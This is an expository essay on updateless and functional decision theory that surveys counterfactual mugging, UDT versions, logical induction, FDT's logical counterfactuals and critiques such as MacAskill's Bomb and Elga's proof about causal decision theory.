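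Paying is easier to accept in a related problem, Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $10,000 when they get there. Once in town, he no longer needs her. But he is alive in town only because he is someone who would pay, so the policy of paying benefits the same person who has to pay. In the mugging, the payer knows it is not in the branch of events where all of the benefit falls, so someone can consistently pay the driver and refuse the mugger.

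People's intuitions also depend on how the problem is described. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Yudkowsky argued that most people agree to pay if such predictors are common and often make these offers. They may agree only because expecting more offers gives them an ordinary reason to pay. Nesov made the offer unique to exclude that reason.

Nesov's readers also proposed a rival predictor, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the mugger. If the agent gives the rival probability *r* and the mugger 1 − *r*, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − *r*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*r*. Refusing is better when *r* is above about 0.33. The usual reply is that a third predictor, which rewards people who would have paid, is just as likely as the rival, so the two cancel out.

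The reply is reasonable, but the $4,950 figure relies on two probabilities of one half, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where they come from. The agent never knew the rules without also knowing the result. To get the probabilities, it has to imagine a state of knowledge that includes the predictor's announcement of the game but not how the coin landed. Someone who advises the agent to follow its earlier plan therefore also has to specify which plan they mean and how much the agent is assumed to have known when making it.

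### The high and low cards

Demski and Garrabrant give a version with no strange predictor or large sums, in which Alice and Bob play a game once. Alice draws a random card, either High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses *p*² if the card is Low and (1 − *p*)² if it is High, so he does best by stating what he believes. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

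Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, the best possible result for her. But if she is someone who shows Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High.

| Alice's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a Low card, hide a High one | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide either card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If she always hides her card, Bob learns nothing and gives a probability of one half, so she loses 25 cents whichever card she has. Before the draw, she would commit to hiding it, but after drawing a Low card, she would rather show it.

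This is counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes. The Low card corresponds to tails. If Alice hides it, she loses 25 cents she could have kept, just as the payer gives up $100. In return, she loses 25 cents instead of $1 if she draws the High card, just as the payer gains $10,000 on heads. Bob plays the predictor's role, because what he says when he sees no card depends on what Alice would have done with the other card.

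The card game makes the policy of "paying" seem much less strange, because there it means keeping a secret. People do the same when they decline to deny a false rumour so that their silence about a true one gives nothing away. Diffractor reports that Garrabrant plays social deception games this way, never answering questions about which team he is on, even when the truth would help him. But unlike Alice, people with secrets usually expect more questions later, so their habits don't settle what she should do in a single game.

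### UDT as an algorithm

Updateless decision theory turns policy selection into a general rule. In Dai's first version, now called UDT1, the world is a program and the agent's code, S, is a subroutine of it. Counterfactual mugging can then be written as a short program. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "pay". If the coin lands heads, the program runs the predictor's model of S on the same input, "tails", and adds $10,000 if the model returns "pay".

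McAllister sets out the algorithm formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let *E* be a full history of how all the world programs might run, and let U(*E*) be its utility. The agent also needs what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a function M that gives the probability M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) that *E* would occur if the algorithm returned output *Y* on input *X*. When the agent receives *X*, it does the following.

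1. For each possible output *Y*, it calculates EU(*Y*) = Σ M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*), where the sum runs over all histories.
2. It returns the output with the highest total.

In the mugging, the agent's utility is the average of its balances in the tails program and the heads program. If it returns "pay", the balances are $0 and $10,100, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, both are $100. The theory is updateless in the sense that the agent uses the input "tails" to identify which call to S it is answering, but never to drop the heads program from the average. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the decision as logically affecting both branches, which keep their original weight.

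In 2010 Dai found a fault in this version. Suppose someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other, and they win a prize only if they choose differently. A UDT1 agent that receives 1 compares what would happen if it returned A or B on input 1. The result depends on what the other copy does on input 2, which the agent can't work out because the other copy's reasoning depends on the agent's choice in the same way. If both conclude that A and B are equally good and break the tie alphabetically, both choose A and they lose.

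The later version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. It compares complete mappings *f* from inputs to outputs, using

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*),

picks the best one, and only then looks up the output for the input it received. In the copying game there are four mappings. Two of them give both copies the same letter and lose. The other two win, and since both copies run the same calculation and break ties in the same way, they settle on the same winning mapping. Say it is "A for 1, B for 2". Each copy then plays its part.

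A UDT1 agent could also win if its mathematical intuition predicted that its twin would choose the other letter, but its designer would have to build in the answer. Diffractor compares UDT1 to a team whose members all want the same result but choose their moves separately. Such a team can get stuck when no member can improve the result alone, even if changing their moves together would help everyone.

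### Does UDT assume away self-centred values?

A CDT or EDT agent would want to rewrite itself before the coin toss, but a UDT agent would not. Demski says in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another one. This objection is weaker here than it was against the CDT agent that paid the box seller to cancel a sale, because an agent that refuses the mugger has learned how the coin landed, and people usually think that learning something is a good reason to change a plan.

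*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a compromise that treats paying as cooperation with one's past self, separate from the question of which act is best now. This yields the same recommendations and may be easier to accept, but a sceptic can still ask why anyone owes cooperation to a past self who never made the plan.

A variant of the mugging seems to give a purely selfish reason to pay. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. An agent that would always pay is certain to gain $9,900, while one that would always refuse gets nothing. But an EDT agent may pay in this game without caring about the other branch, because paying now is good evidence that it would have paid there too. So the variant counts against CDT more clearly than it supports UDT.

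UDT's treatment of the original mugging depends on what the agent values. Updating on tails has much the same effect as a change of preferences, because the agent stops caring about its money in the heads branch, whereas an agent that follows UDT keeps caring about both branches. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, traces this to a philosophical outlook in which every outcome of a random event really occurs, in parallel universes, and no self persists through time. On this view, the payer gives up $100 so that someone equally real can have $10,000. Nesov had tried to rule out this defence by supposing that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds, so that hardly anyone receives the money.

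Dai now regards the issue as unsolved, and points out in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that self-centred values don't survive reflection. A selfish woman who is about to be duplicated would want each duplicate to give up $1 whenever that gained the other $10, since she expects to continue as both. Afterwards, each duplicate would want to keep her dollar. UDT avoids this conflict because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, without reference to "me" or "now". Humans do seem to have self-centred values, and Dai doesn't know what they should do about them.

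Unselfish values alone, however, would not make an agent pay the mugger. Suppose an agent wants only that charities have as much money as possible in the actual world. When it sees tails, it knows that paying would leave them with $100 less, so if it updates, it refuses. To make it pay, its designers would have to give it preferences about worlds it knows are not actual. (A follower of David Lewis, who held that "actual" just means "in the world I inhabit", could reply that this agent is self-centred after all.) Designers can give an AI preferences about non-actual worlds, and they have a reason to, since they choose its policy before any coin lands. But that doesn't show that a person who cares only about what really happens is making a mistake by keeping the $100.

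### A prior that contains everything

Even an agent with suitable values needs a prior (the probabilities it starts with) that is good enough to plan from. Demski and Garrabrant object that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation the agent might meet. An embedded agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all the decisions.

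Checking every policy also takes an impractical amount of calculation. Suppose an agent acts ten times, with two options each time, and makes one of two observations between one act and the next. It can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different situations. A policy has to pick an option for each, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. Diffractor shows that the time needed to check them all grows as a double exponential, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of steps.

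The main difficulty for an updateless agent is that it has to know how the world would respond to each policy, because a predictor might react to any part of the policy. A faster computer wouldn't solve this. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor argues that this enormous body of knowledge is placed in the prior with no account of where it came from. The agent appears to manage without learning only because its prior already contains what it would otherwise have to learn.

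No choice of prior will make UDT work well everywhere. For any policy, there is a possible world that rewards exactly that policy and punishes every departure from it, so an agent that does well in one such world does badly in the others. Diffractor responds by considering only worlds regular enough for an agent to learn about, and by looking for a policy that no small change would improve. This approach gives up on perfect coordination between branches. Diffractor presents an algorithm of this kind in the eighth part of the sequence.

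### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent's earlier self is uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. To compare policies, it has to estimate what various programs would do, and it may not have had time to work out these logical facts. In 2009 Dai called this an open problem and used a "mathematical intuition" as a placeholder for a solution.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues supplied much of what was missing in *Logical Induction* (2016). They describe a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement turns out to be provable, so its price, between $0 and $1, serves as the statement's probability. Every day a theorem-prover proves more statements, and traders, which are reasonably fast programs, buy and sell shares. A logical inductor is a method of setting prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited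 loss. If the prices kept missing a simple pattern, some trader would make unlimited profits from it, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern. For example, they come to give each possible value of a very distant digit of pi a probability of about one tenth, long before anyone can calculate the digit.

But the guarantees apply only in the long run. The method would still count as a logical inductor if someone replaced its prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers.

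This is awkward for UDT. With a fair coin, one half was the right probability before the toss, so a plan based on it was good. But an agent that chooses its policy on the first day of the market commits to beliefs that nothing has yet corrected, and if it waits for better beliefs, it has updated on the logical facts it learned in the meantime. Researchers call the attempt to treat such facts as UDT treats the coin "logical updatelessness", and Dai lists it as an unsolved problem.

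### Learning or keeping commitments

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that the difficulty is a trade-off that no better theory will remove. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it pays the agent $1,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. For an agent that assigns probability one half to each possibility, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450.

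If the agent calculates the digit first and finds that it is odd, it will want to refuse, so it has a reason not to do the calculation, or at least not to act on the result. But the digit, like any other mathematical fact, might be useful for something else. Learning helps an agent deal with the world it is in, but an agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns stops cooperating with the versions of itself that would have learned something different.

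Paying is also harder to defend here than with a coin. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but if the digit is odd, it could never have been even. Suppose the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100 based on the same digit. An agent that follows the plan it would have made before learning the digit will keep paying forever for the sake of a mathematically impossible world.

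Soto argues that letting the agent learn everything and then decide which facts to use doesn't solve the problem, because the same problem arises in that decision. If how the agent decides depends on what it has learned, the predictor can take that into account, and the benefit of the commitment is lost. Otherwise, the agent is following a plan it made in ignorance. The agent could avoid this dilemma if it knew exactly when each fact would matter, but agents seldom know in advance what a piece of knowledge will be useful for. An agent that did know could, for instance, plan to calculate the digit only if a quiz-show host asked for it, and to forget it straight afterwards.

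Replying to Soto, Yudkowsky denied that an updateless agent should ever need to stay ignorant. In his view, learning just means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted, and information can't harm someone who responds that way. Soto accepted this description. The agent doesn't avoid information, but it must use its early beliefs to decide beforehand which facts its actions will depend on. If those beliefs are bad, it can lock in a bad policy. Yudkowsky's reply therefore answers the complaint that UDT rewards ignorance, but not the one about the quality of the prior.

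Another reader proposed that an agent should update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It pays when the predictor tosses a coin and refuses when the predictor uses a digit of pi, and the reader accepted losing some money in the second case. Citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between logical and empirical information, and also doubts that other agents would respect the line if they could gain by crossing it.

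One proposed compromise, open-minded updatelessness, lets an agent revise its plan when it thinks of a possibility its earlier self never considered. This directly addresses Demski and Garrabrant's objection. Soto regards it as a sensible way to choose among partial commitments, but not as an escape from the trade-off. Soto also allows that some kinds of fact may nearly always be safe to learn, in which case a well-informed agent would rarely have to choose between knowledge and commitment.

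Soto is concerned about how the reader's boundary affects bargaining, where the facts an agent works out by thinking include what its opponent will do. An agent that updates on those facts gives its opponent a reason to commit first. The boundary also has a drawback in muggings over digits of pi, but that alone would matter little because nobody expects to face one.

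## What does it mean to suppose that a computation gave a different answer?

An agent that compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing has to imagine its own program giving each answer. But a deterministic program gives only one answer to a given input, and that answer is a mathematical fact, like a digit of pi, so at least one of the imagined answers contradicts mathematics. The central rule of functional decision theory (FDT) requires such suppositions. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

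### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and no signal passes between them, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both compute the same sum. Both displays depend on the same function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such dependence, because one would still be pink if the owner of the other had bought a green calculator instead.

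Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a calculator displayed a different answer, a scribe copying it down would write a different answer. Subjunctive dependence would also hold between calculators with no causal link or shared history, such as one built by humans and one built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's model of the agent are like the two calculators. The model can be a simulation or notes on scratch paper, as long as it reliably gives the same answer as the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so its correlation with smoking is more like the matching colours.

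### The three formulas

Suppose an agent has observed *x*. Each theory tells it to choose the act *a* that maximises a different quantity:

- EDT: E(U | Obs = *x*, Act = *a*)
- CDT: E(U | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
- FDT: E(U | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

A CDT agent's graph shows only what causes what. An FDT agent's graph also has nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions. One of these, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*), is the output of the agent's own decision procedure given its probabilities *P*, its graph *G* and its observation *x*. Arrows run from this node to whatever depends on it, such as the agent's act and a predictor's forecast. The FDT agent intervenes on this node, setting it to each possible output in turn, as a CDT agent does with its act.

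The graph contains a node for a function that takes the graph as an input. This circularity is harmless, because quining lets a program refer to its own text, and the graph can include a node for the agent's output before the agent knows what that output is.

EDT and CDT agents rule out every possibility that conflicts with what they have seen. An FDT agent instead uses what it has seen to determine which node it sets, so it can still consider possibilities in which it would have seen something else. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, as UDT1.1 does, but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

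### Running the theory

| Problem | What changes with the output | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The act, the forecast and the contents of the opaque box | The predictor's accuracy |
| Smoking lesion | The act | The lesion and the cancer |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Whether the agent would pay, the driver's forecast and the rescue | The driver's accuracy |

In Newcomb's problem, setting the node to "one box" gives a 0.99 probability that the opaque box is full, for an expected $990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" lowers the probability to 0.01 and the expected sum to $11,000, so the agent takes one box. EDT gives the same figures.

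An agent that is sure of taking one box, and so fairly sure that the box is full, should not switch to taking both. To evaluate that option, it has to set the same node to "two boxes", which also changes the forecast. The agent thinks only that its decision procedure must give the same answer in an accurate model of the agent as it does in the agent itself. It doesn't believe that its choice sends a signal into the past.

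The smoking lesion problem needs a different graph. The lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, so Yudkowsky and Soares include two decision nodes, one for the procedure of an agent that likes smoking and one for that of an agent that slightly dislikes it. The agent doesn't know which procedure controls its body. Neither node has an arrow to the lesion or the cancer. If the probability of the lesion is *p*, setting the first node to "smoke" adds a chance *p* of a pleasure worth $1,000 and changes nothing else. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000, and the agent smokes.

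CDT and EDT both get Parfit's hitchhiker wrong by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. In their version, an agent is stranded in the desert and would lose the equivalent of $1,000,000 by dying there. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. CDT and EDT agents can foresee that they would gain nothing by paying once they reached the city, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind.

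An FDT agent in the city sets the node for "what I do once I am in the city". If the driver errs 1% of the time in either direction, the output "pay" has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and the output "refuse" has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, so the agent pays even though it is already safe.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the full box in place of the rescue. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing is responsible, because death in the desert is vivid and cheating a rescuer is wrong. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. A causal decision theorist can accept this explanation and conclude instead that paying the driver is decent but doesn't serve the agent's own interests.

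### Where does the graph come from?

In all these examples, a person who understood the problem drew the arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and returns the probabilities an agent should have when it supposes the sentence is true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has the right graph. Pearl showed how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has a similar method for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and aren't sure that a solution would fit within Pearl's framework.

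Such a method would need a criterion for when two physical processes compute the same function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. The two calculators compute the same function in different notation if the sign means "positive" there, but different functions if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and that the function each one computes depends on how people interpret it.

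*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that both calculators contain the same addition procedure, and that one of them then does something extra with the sign. This reply resolves the example but not MacAskill's broader worry. On most accounts of physical computation, one process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under some mapping, supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different.

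Imperfect copies raise another difficulty. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other program runs the agent's own procedure, and a fault reverses its move 20% of the time, FDT gives 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting. If the two instead run unrelated procedures that match 80% of the time because they share a bias, changing the agent's output would not change the other program's move, and defecting is better by 1. The agent therefore can't choose a move from the 80% figure alone. Most real near-copies share only some of their reasoning, and FDT has no rule for these cases.

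The same gap affects an agent's own future choices. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that values fitness at $1,000,000 and skipping a day at the gym at $1,000. An FDT agent goes to the gym today because it will face the same decision next week and, if there are "no relevant differences", will decide the same way. They don't say whether being tired next week would count as a relevant difference.

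### Supposing the impossible

Even a complete list of copies would not settle which other mathematical facts change, as Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, and derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If an FDT agent reasoned this way, it would conclude that if it took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also hold a million, and that every other claim would be true as well.

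The agent therefore has to follow some consequences of its supposition and ignore others. Schwarz argues that this makes the agent's probabilities incoherent, because it remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a theorem of Joyce's that derives expected-utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference and belief, but the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. Schwarz also asks whether the supposition changes the agent's outputs in other decision problems. If it does, the agent might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

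Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical. Mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor's forecast would change, and people answer those fairly well.

The comparison with unproved conjectures is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false doesn't know that it is true, whereas an FDT agent may already know its own output. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the agent's supposition to asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians have proved, were false. This parallel is closer, but it is far less clear that the question has an answer.

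Yudkowsky and Soares reject the apparently easier question of what would happen if the agent used a different decision procedure, which it certainly could have done. The predictor has modelled the agent's actual procedure, so to get the right forecast, the agent would have to suppose that every model of that procedure behaved like the alternative. This brings back the original supposition that the computation gave a different answer.

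Schwarz suggests supposing only "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act", which is possible even if it is false. This supposition also avoids a strange result of supposing that FDT itself gives a different recommendation. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT. A reader replied that the case leads to an endless regress of fathers who each reason like their sons. Schwarz answered that the case is still possible because the father need only have been likely to reason this way.

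### Bomb

In his best-known objection, MacAskill grants that the suppositions make sense. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted the agent would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

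FDT recommends the left box. If the agent's procedure returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "left" too, there would be no bomb, and the agent would save $100. MacAskill thinks this recommendation violates Guaranteed Payoffs, which he considers a minimal requirement on any decision theory. Under this requirement, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff.

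FDT's answer follows from comparing the expected losses of two policies. A policy of taking the right box always costs $100. A policy of taking the left box loses nothing unless the predictor errs, so its expected loss is the badness of burning to death divided by a trillion trillion. The left box is the better policy unless that death is worse than losing $10²⁶. An agent that considers it infinitely bad would take the right box under FDT as well.

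*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* defends taking the left box on the grounds that agents who would take it almost never see a bomb. It borrows a reader's comparison, in which criticizing this choice is like mocking plane crash victims for boarding. The comparison is weak because the agent can see the bomb, whereas the passengers didn't know the plane would crash.

Demski's better answer to MacAskill is that whoever states a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do from that starting point. The predictor's error rate already implies that things could have gone otherwise, so those possibilities should count. MacAskill objects that, by this standard, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches should keep choosing avocado after discovering that they prefer hummus. Demski replies that the best policy, judged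 from the start, is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. A policy can respond to evidence, and choosing one from the start differs from ordinary updating only when the agent's response in one case affects what happens in others.

This reply answers the objection that FDT agents ignore what they learn, but it doesn't show that someone facing the bomb has a reason to die for the sake of cases that did not happen. The same disagreement arises in counterfactual mugging, where the agent loses much less by sticking to the policy.

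Another of MacAskill's readers noticed that the problem doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, a real agent that sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake and can take the right box without affecting the forecast. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* specifies that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. In that version, FDT still recommends the left box.

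### Which predictors count?

MacAskill imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor doesn't model anyone's reasoning and knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT seems to treat this as a mere correlation and to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the original argument for taking one box didn't depend on how the predictor makes her forecasts. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts the recommendation but denies that it is a fault, since the agent's decision procedure doesn't influence a forecast based on nationality.

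That answer is consistent, but it means that the predictor's method matters even when it doesn't affect her accuracy. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) sharpens the objection with two predictors who always agree. One tests for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. The other runs a simulation that errs in exactly the same cases. FDT recommends taking both boxes from the gene tester and one box from the simulator. Suppose both send their predictions to a machine that fills the boxes according to whichever arrives first. It seems absurd that the right choice should depend on which prediction that is.

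A functional decision theorist can reply that the two predictors agree only in the actual case. If the agent's procedure gave a different output, the simulation would change but the gene would not. The same distinction lets an FDT agent smoke in the lesion problem, so giving it up would undermine the case for smoking there. But the reply depends entirely on supposing that the procedure gave a different output, and critics find that supposition obscure.

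*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) mainly argues that the supposition is meaningless. Unless a predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, her algorithm differs from the agent's. FDT then requires a fact about what her algorithm would output in a mathematically impossible world where the agent's algorithm behaved differently. The essay denies that such facts exist and concludes that FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem.

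It also considers an obvious repair, in which the agent asks what it would expect if it learned that its algorithm returned a particular output. That question is meaningful, but asking it turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Learning that its algorithm chooses to smoke would be evidence that the agent has the lesion, so it would refrain. The agent could ignore this evidence by counting only what it learns about other algorithms, since a lesion isn't an algorithm, but it would still refrain if some algorithm checked for the lesion and damaged the health of those who had it.

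*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) answers FDT's critics by assuming that the agent and the predictor subjunctively depend on the same procedure. One-boxing follows from that assumption, but the critics are asking what makes it true. Still, it seems too strong to call the supposition of a different answer meaningless when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. If the procedure gave a different answer, it is hard to see what that could mean for the copy except that it would give that answer too. For other predictors, FDT is better described as an outline of a theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares more or less say.

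### Does CDT also imagine the impossible?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that rival theories also have to reason about impossible situations. If a CDT agent has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and is asked what would have happened if it had taken one, it will say that it would have left with nothing, which describes a world where a predictor that never errs has made an error. They compare this to asking what would happen if a working calculator displayed 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum was still 7336.

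Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine this. When they ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they suppose that its decision function also returned "one box". In that case the predictor has made a mistake, which is possible if she is fallible. Schwarz says that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT never require impossible suppositions, and that Pearl's probably doesn't either.

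This answer works for fallible predictors. It is harder to give if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the laws and the state of the world long ago then determine what the agent will do. To suppose that the agent acts differently, a causal theorist must suppose a different past or different laws. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) proves that this creates a conflict between two verdicts that causal theorists find attractive.

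Let *D* be the claim that certain deterministic laws hold, and suppose the agent thinks *D* is more likely true than false. In one case, it cares only about speaking the truth. It endorses *D* by raising its hand and denies *D* by keeping it down, so it should obviously raise its hand. In the other case, the agent has the same beliefs but cares about *H*, the claim that *D* and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that it raises its hand. It strongly wants *H* to be true and slightly prefers to keep its hand down. It can't influence the world of 1900, so by the causal argument for taking two boxes, it should keep its hand down.

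Elga considers every theory on which an act's value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it performs the act. EDT and most versions of CDT belong to this family. P↑ denotes the agent's probabilities on the supposition that the hand goes up, and P↓ denotes those on the supposition that it stays down. We can state the proof as follows.

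1. The first verdict requires P↑(*D*) > P↓(not *D*).
2. The second verdict has to hold however small the preference for keeping the hand down, which requires P↑(*H*) ≤ P↓(*H*).
3. If the hand goes up and *D* is true, *H* is true. So P↑(*D*) ≤ P↑(*H*).
4. If the hand stays down and *H* is true, *D* is false. So P↓(*H*) ≤ P↓(not *D*).
5. Steps 2 to 4 give P↑(*D*) ≤ P↓(not *D*), which contradicts step 1.

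A causal theorist can avoid the problem by allowing that the agent's choice influences the laws, by allowing that the past would have been different, or by leaving this family of theories. One way to leave it is to use counterfactuals that involve impossible worlds, and Elga cites a 2014 piece by Schwarz as one attempt. Another is to hold the laws fixed in one decision and the past in another, but this requires a rule for which to hold fixed when a decision combines the two. Elga, a causal theorist, finds every option uncomfortable and doesn't choose among them.

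The result partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Causal theorists also have to decide what stays fixed when they suppose that an agent does something it was never going to do, and they have not agreed on an answer. But a world with a different past or different laws is logically possible. FDT's problem is harder because it needs an account of worlds with different arithmetic, which are logically impossible.

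### Doing without impossible worlds

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor tries to remove the need for such worlds. Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A was always going to return X. If the robot could still have taken Y, there is a possible world where A returns Y, and that world is incoherent.

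Taylor's first proposal, counterfactual nonrealism, is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out what would follow from each action and choose on that basis. Once it knows its action, the question no longer applies. Agents that choose by proof work roughly this way, and they run into the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. The view also makes it hard for one agent to assess another's choice, because an observer with more computing power may already know what the other agent will do.

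Taylor came to favour the other proposal, policy-dependent source code. Under this proposal, if the robot had taken Y on seeing code A, its code would not have been A, so it would have seen different code, say B. The robot therefore imagines a coherent world in which its programmers wrote a different program. This resembles Schwarz's suggestion of supposing that one is a different kind of agent. The drawback is that the code an agent sees depends on its whole policy, so what it sees now can depend on what it would do later.

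A reader objected that these coherent worlds may be very unlike ours. Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. Such programs may be most likely in strange worlds where going right pays $100, so the agent would go right for a bad reason. Taylor replied that imagining a program that always maximises its payoff choosing the smaller one is even stranger. Both points seem correct. The proposal avoids a contradiction, but the agent still has to know which possible program to imagine, and Taylor acknowledges that nobody has worked this out.

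Evidential approaches do without counterfactuals altogether. While an agent is unsure what its procedure will return, it can calculate the expected utility conditional on each output:

E(U | FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*).

Yudkowsky and Soares mention this as a possible version of their theory, but nobody has defined conditional probabilities for mathematical sentences that are known to be false. The reader who objected to Taylor's proposal suggests treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, so that it can have a value even when the condition has probability zero. The reader claims that an agent using such probabilities could avoid the mistakes in the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

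An evidential agent can handle a copy that matches it 80% of the time without knowing why they match, because it needs only the 80% figure. This is an advantage over FDT. But because the agent ignores the reasons for a correlation, it treats correlations with genes and lesions like correlations with predictors. Its supporters must either accept the resulting verdicts or explain the correlations away, as the tickle defence does.

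### Is there a right theory?

MacAskill would keep CDT and apply it separately to acts, characters and rules, an approach he calls global CDT. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act, while a cooperative character is the right one to have because other people respond to what someone is like. These verdicts don't contradict each other, since one is about an act and the other is about a character. A functional decision theorist will ask why an agent should have a disposition that reliably produces the wrong act.

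Some people go further and say that no fact settles which decision theory is right. Computer scientists don't argue about whether Turing machines or register machines are the true model of computation. They use whichever suits the task. Calling one decision theory better than another seems more objective, because we can ask which leads to better results. But that is also a question about what would happen, and people can make it precise in several ways:

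- If a miracle overrode an agent's program after the predictor had made her forecast, taking both boxes would pay more.
- Among actual agents facing a reliable predictor, those who take one box end up richer.
- If someone changed the program before the predictor examined it, a program that takes one box would do better, but changing a program so that it refuses to smoke would not prevent a lesion.

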